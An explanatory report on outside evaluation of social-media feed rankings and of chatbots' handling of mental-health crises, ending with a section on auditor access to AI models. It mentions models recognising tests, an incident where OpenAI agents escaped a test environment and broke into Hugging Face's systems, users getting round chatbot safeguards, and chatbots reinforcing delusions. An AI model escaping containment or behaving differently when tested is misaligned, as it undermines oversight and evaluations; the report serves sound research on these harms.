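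Twitter already offered its users a chronological feed of recent tweets from the accounts they followed, as an alternative to its engagement-based feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds for 806 US users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-based feed and covered the page so that they could not read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to fetch the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They left out advertisements.

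Each participant then read both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. For every tweet, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they rated its political leaning and said whether its author was hostile to the other side and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Because everyone rated tweets from both of their own feeds, differences between people could not explain the results.

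The table gives the differences between the engagement-based and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the engagement-based feed was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
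| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

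When Milli and colleagues surveyed Twitter users, they preferred the tweets in the engagement-based feed only slightly overall, and liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, and a firm looking only at that figure would conclude that users preferred it.

Readers said the feed made them feel happier, but also more angry, sad and anxious. The researchers had expected the increase in happiness, but thought the other three emotions would decrease. People may also tell a researcher that they want less political anger than they would really choose, but that would not affect the finding that the feed favoured angry and hostile tweets. The researchers got similar results when GPT-4, rather than the participants, rated the tweets.

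A more recent study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also concluded that X's feed puts engagement first. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the feed showed more "ragebait" to people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons that are still unclear.

### Ranking by what users say they want

One possible remedy is to show people what they say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The researchers then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty each person had rated, breaking ties at random.

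The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one, and it made readers happier. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer tweets from Republicans and fewer attacks on Democrats, but about as many attacks on Republicans as before. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about each side.

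Some people apparently want a one-sided feed even after thinking about it. This complicates the idea that engagement ranking exploits impulses and that following users' considered wishes would correct it. Serving users' wishes and exposing them to other views are separate goals, so each needs its own metric.

When the researchers made a small change to the simulation, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility without becoming more one-sided. They had very few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, whereas a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side. But platforms rarely know what users think of individual posts, because few people answer surveys or press a "not interested" button.

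### Switching the algorithm on and off

Milli and colleagues' participants rated tweets one at a time on a single occasion, so the study can't show whether seeing such tweets for months changes anyone's attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied longer-term effects, also without X's help, by asking people to use one of its two feeds. According to Nature Asia, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023.

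People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, moved towards conservative policy priorities and followed more conservative activists. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) offers a partial explanation. People who returned to the chronological feed kept following the activists, so the algorithm's earlier recommendations still influenced what they saw.

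The chronological feed is therefore a flawed standard of comparison, because it still reflects some of the algorithm's past influence and favours accounts that post constantly. It is also only one alternative to ranking for engagement. Neither switch in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment changed affective polarisation (how much people dislike supporters of the other party), but a ranking designed to reduce it might.

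### Reordering a live feed

Researchers can test a ranking built for engagement by changing the feed inside the user's browser. If a platform claims that any alternative would be worse or would drive users away, researchers can build one and measure its effects.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. When a participant opened the feed, a browser extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts expressing at least four of them made up about 11% of the average feed. The server moved these posts far down the feed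 in one experiment and inserted more of them in the other. Control groups in both experiments kept X's order.

The study lasted ten days, the first three with unchanged feeds, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval only just excludes zero, but the two experiments are more convincing together because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

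In surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and concluded that any effect was probably small. That conclusion is open to doubt. In the experiment that hid hostile posts, participants liked 4.15% of posts and reshared 0.46%, compared with 4.96% and 0.74% in the control group. Those differences could be due to chance, but if the 16% fall in likes were real, a platform would not ignore it.

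### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A much larger experiment tested several alternatives at once. In January 2024, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024) invited researchers to design better ranking algorithms and offered $60,000 in prizes. Testing each algorithm would cost about $50,000, mostly to recruit and pay participants. Judges eventually picked three of the 21 entries, and the organisers added two of their own.

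Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report the results. A browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 US users between September 2024 and February 2025. Each participant kept the platforms' own rankings or received one of these:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
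- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted items from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. The organisers compare this to undoing about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States, but it is a small change on that scale.

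The result is also uncertain because the researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, so a false positive on at least one of them would not be surprising. All five rankings appeared to reduce polarisation, which is encouraging, but they shared a control group. If that group had become more polarised by chance, all five rankings would have appeared to reduce polarisation even if they had no effect. The best reason to believe the result is that it broadly agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, which used different participants and a different ranking.

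With the new rankings, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The paper's full title says polarisation can be reduced "without Sacrificing Engagement", but Stafford objects in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. Stafford speculates that time on X rose because the platform had become so infuriating that participants found the new rankings a relief. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers say in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they don't know the reason. Still, the X result shows that a platform's own ranking does not always maximise the time people spend on it.

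Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, such as fewer meaningful connections or more content they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. Add News may therefore have been one of the least pleasant rankings to use, although it had the largest estimated benefit for polarisation. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation almost as much without a significant decline in users' experience. None of the rankings had a detectable effect on well-being, which the researchers measured with the WHO-5 questionnaire.

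### Volunteers, phones and creators

These experiments depend on people willing to let researchers monitor and alter their feeds. In the Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between rankings is probably fair. But the participants were not typical Americans. For example, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

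The extensions also worked only on computers. Participants still saw the platforms' usual rankings on their phones, where most people use social media, so the experiments may understate what a full change would do. The experiments were also too short to show what would happen over years. Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds for a week, and most of the Challenge's participants had used their new ranking for three or four months when they took the final survey.

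No browser extension can show how creators would respond if a platform adopted a new ranking for everyone, because the participants saw posts written to succeed under the old one. Stray and colleagues expect the benefits to grow as journalists and politicians learn that constructive posts reach more people. But creators might learn to imitate whatever the software rewards. The Challenge's researchers had to drop a measure of "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used it, people could have gained reach by padding their posts. X already has a similar problem with replies. According to Mick, X now labels posts that solicit replies, and according to its code, predicted replies to such posts should not count.

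Outsiders can also test rankings on Bluesky, a smaller social network where users can choose feeds that other people have built. In September 2026, Stray and Renée DiResta introduced MySky, which lets Bluesky users see how their feed works and change it (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*). MySky could show whether people choose a different ranking and keep using it without being paid, though creators will have little reason to adapt to it unless it becomes popular.

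## How can outsiders test a chatbot's effect on well-being?

Most outside evaluators send chatbots messages from invented users and grade the replies, because researchers cannot ethically assign people who are suicidal or losing touch with reality to a dangerous chatbot and wait for the results. The answers such people receive may be the most important ones. Outsiders also can't rearrange a chatbot's answers the way a browser extension rearranges existing posts in a social media feed, because a chatbot writes each answer for one person, in private. A few evaluators instead follow real people for weeks or months and measure how they feel.

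### Transluce's simulated users

In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published what it called the most expansive independent evaluation to date of how AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis. It tested 77 variants of models that eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had released since May 2024.

Each test starts with a simulated user, a model instructed to play a person. Transluce created 157 of these characters, who have suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and made many of them deliberately difficult. In an invented example, the character is a man who has hardly slept for four nights and believes that a radio station is sending him instructions. The model playing him uses his profile to write a message requesting the chatbot's help with a letter to the station, and the two continue the conversation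 from there. Another model then uses a written definition of a behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, to judge whether the chatbot did it in the transcript.

Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations totaling over a million messages, or about 20 messages each. If it spread them evenly, each character talked to each variant about four times. Repetition helps because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. *Toward a public science of model behavior* explains that evaluators can also replay the same conditions with different models, which they can't do with real people. But four conversations with the same character will tend to be similar, so the roughly 650 conversations per variant are less informative than conversations with 650 different people would be.

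The judges looked for 14 behaviours. Transluce defined these with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that supports people by text message. The effects on people in crisis are well understood for half of the behaviours and less clear for the rest, which are more exploratory.

Simulated users may not write like real ones. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tried to make them more realistic by scanning a week of their users' chats and sending Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. These patterns can improve how the simulated users write, but the 157 difficult cases are still not a representative sample. A model that reinforces delusions in 10% of Transluce's conversations may do so much less often with real users, or more often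 if real conversations last longer.

Other researchers have used the same approach on a smaller scale. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes SIM-VAIL, a framework from a group that included staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI. The group tested nine chatbots with 30 user profiles in 810 conversations, an average of three per pairing, and also found that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns of thought in vulnerable users.

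### Safer answers and practical tasks

Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models were much more likely than older ones to direct users to human support. The recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with a story about suicide when details suggested it was about the user. In the few remaining cases where a model gave practical help with preparing for death, it often helped the user write a farewell note to family or friends.

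A chatbot's responses to creative writing requests are hard to grade because the same request can come from a novelist, a bereaved person trying to make sense of a death, or someone planning harm. A model that refused all three would avoid helping the third but fail the other two, who have good reasons to write. The evaluator therefore has to decide how to weigh unnecessary refusals against harmful help, as a court weighs the two kinds of error in a risk score.

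Fried and Mills report that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support but still write the farewell note. An evaluator who checked only for a crisis line would pass that response, while one who checked only for the note would miss the improvement over an older model that wrote it without expressing concern. Scoring each behaviour separately, as Transluce did, shows both the improvement and the remaining fault.

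### The app and the API

Most evaluators test a model through its API, but most people use an app. The app may add its own instructions and filters, and it may show a banner with details of a crisis service when someone mentions suicide. An API test could therefore make a product seem more dangerous than it is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their models in the API and in the apps. Transluce found that, apart from the banners, the models were not generally safer in the apps.

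That suggests the replies outsiders collect with only an API account are a reasonable guide to what the firms' app users read. The finding does not settle how dangerous the older models were. Their developers had already removed them from the apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API, without the safeguards that users may have had at the time. The improvement for users could therefore be smaller than the fall from 69–82% suggests.

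### When the judge is wrong

No team of clinicians could read 50,000 conversations quickly, so large evaluations depend on automated judges. Even a small error rate can greatly distort the results when the behaviour being measured is rare. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of the conversations in which the behaviour occurs and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The table shows the results it would give for 1,000 conversations.

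| True rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 1% | 9 | 30 | 3.9% |
| 2% | 18 | 29 | 4.7% |
| 75% | 675 | 8 | 68% |

When the true rate is 2%, the judge reports 4.7%, and most of the conversations it flags are false alarms. If a developer then halves the true rate, the reported rate falls only to 3.9%. The distortion is much less serious for common behaviours. A judge like this could easily distinguish Transluce's older models from its newer ones, but it could not reliably rank two models that both scored around 3%.

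An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the 2% example, this gives (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 0.02. But if the judge's false-alarm rate is really 4%, the true rate is only about 0.9% for the same reported figure. To estimate a 3% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, clinicians would have to read about 1,100 conversations in which the behaviour did not occur. Transluce checked its judges partly against human labels and published more than a million of the judges' decisions so that other researchers can look for mistakes.

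Evaluators can avoid automated judges by testing few enough answers for people to grade. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* by Draelos and colleagues, in which four models each answered 222 questions written to sound like real patients' questions, and 16 physicians graded the 888 answers. The physicians rated 21.6% of Claude's answers as problematic, compared with 43.2% of Llama's. They rated 5% of Claude's answers as unsafe, compared with 13.5% of GPT-4o's.

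The physicians could recognise a medical error by the chatbot that an automated judge might make too. But each model answered only 222 questions, so Claude's 5% represents about 11 answers. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and paediatrics, so the results concern the safety of medical advice more than its effect on mood or relationships. The study appeared in February 2026, and by August GPT-4o was no longer available in ChatGPT.

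### How often do chatbots fail to refer people to help?

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October 2026, reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. The research it describes appears to be *DistressBench*, by Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), who work for Scale AI. Scale AI supplies data and testing to AI developers, and Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025.

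Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Unlike Transluce's characters, these users follow a fixed script, so they can't react to what the chatbot says. Most of the longer conversations contain only three user messages. The clinicians also revised or wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. Three automated judges vote on whether the chatbot's final reply meets each criterion, and the reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. For example, if naming a crisis line has a weight of 20, asking whether the user is safe has 12 and avoiding moralising has 8, a reply that meets only the last two scores 20 out of 40, or 50%.

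Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of 25 models, at 88.4%, and the median score was 71.4%. The models rarely wrote anything harmful, but the median model met only 46% of the criteria for calming the situation. Longer replies tended to score higher, perhaps because they had more room to satisfy the criteria. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell from first place to seventh, though they note that naming a crisis line or making a safety plan also makes a reply longer.

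In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. This figure was widely reported, and Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, wrongly took it to mean that the models had not directed suicidal users to a hotline. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that 77% named a crisis line or emergency service and 94.5% offered some route to human help. At these rates, out of 1,000 conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, about 353 would lack a specified step, but only about 19 would offer no route to human help.

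The missing steps can still matter, because a general suggestion to talk to someone may be little use to a person in immediate danger. In 18% of the sampled conversations, the final reply offered no way to get help, sometimes because the model had mentioned one earlier and did not repeat it. However, the judges graded only the model's text, and an app might have shown some of the missing information in a banner.

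Rein and colleagues compared the judges with three clinicians on a sample of 75 conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judges' majority vote had an average kappa of 0.73 with the individual clinicians, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians themselves. A vote among three raters smooths out individual mistakes, so the higher kappa does not show that the judges are more expert than the clinicians. A panel of different models ranked the chatbots almost identically, so the ranking does not depend on a judge favouring models from its own developer.

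The clinicians agreed much less when Rein and colleagues asked them to label each turn of a conversation. Their kappa was about 0.03, barely better than chance, and the researchers withdrew their analysis of how the chatbots' behaviour changed from turn to turn. An automated judge would not have solved the problem, because there were no reliable human labels to check it against.

### Long conversations and models that recognise tests

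Short tests may miss harms that build up slowly. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that in tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, safeguards weakened over longer conversations and the chatbots became distracted. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six models tested by the company Mpathic mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Rein and colleagues also found lower scores in multi-turn conversations, 68.5% compared with 74.2%, but the longer conversations may have been harder.

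Real harmful conversations can be much longer than simulated ones. Futurism describes an analysis of 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The conversations averaged 82 messages, about four times as many as in Transluce's tests. The chatbots seemed to encourage delusional beliefs, particularly in users who had formed close emotional bonds with them.

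Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of this kind to build a test called DelusionEval. They give a model part of a real conversation and grade its response to the user's next message. The test includes 589 conversation histories from 18 people. The model responds to an accumulated history, which a new simulated user lacks, but the test can't show how the conversation would have gone if that model had been answering from the start. Because all 18 people reported harm, their transcripts can help explain how delusions grow but not how often chatbots cause them.

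Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and realistic transcripts may help with this problem too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave more carefully than it would with a real user, so its good results would be weaker evidence.

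Simulated users may be easy to spot, especially if they reveal a textbook crisis within a few messages. However, the institute's figure does not come from mental health conversations, and recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. An evaluator can ask the model afterwards what it thought was happening, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their hiring audit, and compare its behaviour in conversations where it did and did not suspect a test. It would be better to compare the simulated results with anonymised records of how the same model treated real users, but only the firm has those records.

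### Why evaluators disagree

Chatbots' reported failure rates vary widely. Besides the studies above, Voss mentions a September 2026 test by the company Vals AI, and Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) covers a November 2026 report by CCDH, a non-profit that campaigns against online harm.

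| Evaluator | Users | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce, August 2026 | Simulated people in crisis | Reinforcing delusions or mania | 2–36% of conversations, recent models |
| Rein and colleagues, October 2026 | Clinicians' scripts | Recognising a crisis but missing any specified step towards help | 35.3% of conversations in which the model recognised the crisis |
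| Vals AI, September 2026 | Simulated teenagers | A safety error | Nearly 30% of conversations |
| *JAMA Network Open* study, 2025 | Simulated teenagers | No referral to appropriate resources | About 25% of conversations, general chatbots |
| CCDH, November 2026 | Simulated children | A harmful response | 41% of ChatGPT's responses |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show that chatbots became more dangerous between August and November. Results also depend on whether evaluators count replies or whole conversations. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, a conversation with ten replies has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. One evaluator could report 5% and another 40% for the same chatbot, and both would be correct.

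Results also depend on the threshold for passing. The median model in DistressBench met 71.4% of the weighted criteria but met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, in which researchers graded responses to suicidal messages as adequate, marginal or inadequate. The failure rate depends on whether marginal responses count as failures.

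Evaluators disagree most strikingly about ChatGPT. Transluce's August report found clear progress in recent models, including OpenAI's. In October, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, concluded that the teen version of ChatGPT had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). In November, CCDH reported its 41% figure.

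This is partly because the evaluators tested different products and promises. Common Sense Media rated a version for teenagers, which parents reasonably expect to be more protective than a version for adults. CCDH checked whether OpenAI had kept its promises to children and their parents. It found, for example, that ChatGPT almost never notified parents when a simulated child seemed to be in crisis. Transluce measured conversational behaviour, so a missing notification would not have affected its results.

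The users' behaviour probably mattered more than their age. In DistressBench, models scored 70.7% with users under 18 and 71.0% with adults, though the test did not examine whether the answers suited a child. CCDH's researchers doubled the share of harmful responses to 82% by using simple techniques to get round the safeguards. Testing with determined users measures how well safeguards resist pressure, which matters to parents whose 13-year-old might try to get round them. Testing with less persistent users measures how often people encounter harm without seeking it.

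Firms update chatbots often, so changes to the product may also explain some of the difference. Evaluators could check this by rerunning each other's tests on the same version. Until they do, the August and November results are compatible, because a chatbot can be much safer than its predecessors in an obvious crisis and still be unsafe for a child who knows how to get round its safeguards.

### From good answers to better lives

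A good response in a test is only a proxy for a good outcome, since a chatbot may name the right crisis line to someone who never calls it. According to Voss, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line says it is unclear who follows through on such referrals and whether the handoff to a human works. Rein and colleagues do not claim that a high score predicts less harm, and they found only weak evidence that their scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

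Crisis tests also leave out most of what people discuss with chatbots. In September 2026 OpenAI published a benchmark, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, partly to cover everyday situations such as stress or a difficult relationship. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies. That criticism is fair, but like the crisis tests, the new benchmark grades a chatbot's answers, so it can't show whether a user sees friends less often after months of pleasant conversations.

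To measure a chatbot's effect on well-being, researchers have to follow its users over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

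The assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. With about 327 people for each of the three modes, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.22 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller effects. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without it.

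UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that compared a chatbot with alternatives. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot helped no more than the journal did. An expert using a rubric would probably rate a supportive chatbot highly for compassion, so this trial illustrates how good answers can fail to produce the expected benefit.

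Each group had only about 99 students, so a modest benefit from the chatbot could have gone undetected. New students are also surrounded by potential friends. A chatbot might help or harm a housebound person more, because they have fewer alternatives.

### Longer trials and usage records

Two or four weeks is too short to show whether a chatbot gradually replaces friends. According to 404 Media, the lab that ran the student trial also surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that those who reported using chatbots more were lonelier. Repeated surveys can help show whether heavier use or greater loneliness came first, but a bereavement or a move to a new city might cause both.

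A longer trial could deal with this by asking a randomly chosen group of regular users to stop or cut down for several months, and measuring everyone's loneliness and contact with friends before, during and after. Some would ignore the request, but researchers should still count them in the group they were assigned to. A firm could run a cheaper version by adding a well-being questionnaire to its A/B tests.

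Even a long trial would rarely be large enough to study the worst outcomes. Suppose one user in 1,000 attempts suicide during a trial, and a safer chatbot would halve that rate. By the formula used earlier for hiring tests, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers therefore still need simulations to study rare emergencies, and trials are better suited to common harms such as loneliness.

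Usage records would help evaluators interpret failure rates from simulated conversations, because they show how often each situation arises. Suppose one in 1,000 users has delusions, and a chatbot mishandles conversations with 20% of them and encourages unhealthy dependence in 2% of everyone else. Out of a million users, that is 200 people in the first group and about 20,000 in the second. The simulated failure rates alone would make the delusions look like the larger problem, even though the dependence would affect far more people. Evaluators would still have to judge how serious each harm is to decide which matters more.

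Outsiders have little evidence of this kind. SmarterArticles describes an August 2026 review that began with 3,137 papers and selected 119 on how chatbots might harm mental health. The reviewers catalogued 22 types of harm but concluded that it was unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how they affect users. Transluce has published an anonymised dataset describing how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which should help researchers choose more representative test cases.

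Researchers can't determine outcomes from conversation records alone. Someone who stops writing to a chatbot may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or become much worse. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need users' permission to link their records to surveys that continue after they leave.

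## How much access do outside evaluators need?

An outside evaluator might ask a firm for many things, including usage records, but deeper access is not always more useful. By asking enough questions through an ordinary account, an evaluator can find out whether a chatbot gives Welsh speakers worse answers than English speakers, but they could not learn from even a complete copy of the model whether its users have become lonelier.

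### What access can include

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. An evaluator with black-box access usually gets only the finished text, but some APIs also return the probabilities.

Access to the probabilities can greatly reduce the number of requests an evaluator needs. Suppose a screening model would say "yes" to a certain CV 30% of the time, but only 25% of the time with a different name at the top. As in the earlier hiring example, an evaluator who sees only the answers would need about 1,250 for each version. One who sees the probabilities needs a single request for each version, though the evaluator would still need many different CVs. The shortcut fails if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of "yes" then depends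 on what it has just written.

A model turns input into output through a series of layers. The intermediate numbers these layers produce, called activations, can contain information that doesn't appear in the reply. Some evaluators also want to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, to find out what it can do without its safeguards.

Other kinds of access concern the firm rather than the model, including training data, usage records, internal test results and emails, conversations with staff, and enough time to use any of this. A firm can grant one kind and refuse another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days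 at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything in their report that was not already public.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

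| Level | The model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training; safety filters on or off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, a summary of internal test results, how well the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the software picks tokens | Settings used in the product, detailed descriptions of the firm's own tests | At least 20 business days |
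| AL3 | Full access to activations, more flexible fine-tuning, direct access to the safety filters | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than an ordinary account. The 20-day figure comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues thought firms could already offer AL2 safely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a proprietary model.

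The access levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, so they focus on what a model can do without its safeguards. None of them includes usage records or experiments on users. An evaluator with AL3 access could therefore still be unable to tell how often a firm's chatbot encourages dependence.

Charnock and colleagues also make the testable claim that one kind of access mostly can't replace another, although access to token probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline.

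### What queries, computing power and internal access add

Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with "probes", small neural networks trained to carry out audits. They varied how much of the audited model's inner workings each probe received, how many queries it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, giving some wider gaps than others. Each probe then estimated the gap of classifiers not used in its training, based on 4 to 100 queries and each classifier's answers. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, but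 access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3.

Internal access adds little here because the fairness gap is defined by the outputs. The auditor's main problem is having too few outputs. If a classifier outputs yes for about half of each group, an auditor who counts the answers to 50 queries per group will typically misestimate the gap by about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 queries per group, the typical error falls to about 1 point. An auditor who can send that many queries has little need for a large probe, so computing power probably matters less in practice than it did in this experiment.

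The second task was to catch a firm that cheats. Suppose an auditor submits a woman's job application, and the firm secretly runs a similar man's application through the model and reports that result instead. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they substituted the answer to a similar input that produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

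Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes that received only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries they had. A bare "yes" could have come from either application, so an auditor would already have to know the model to tell which one produced it. On average, adding the model's numerical score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains more information about which application the model actually processed.

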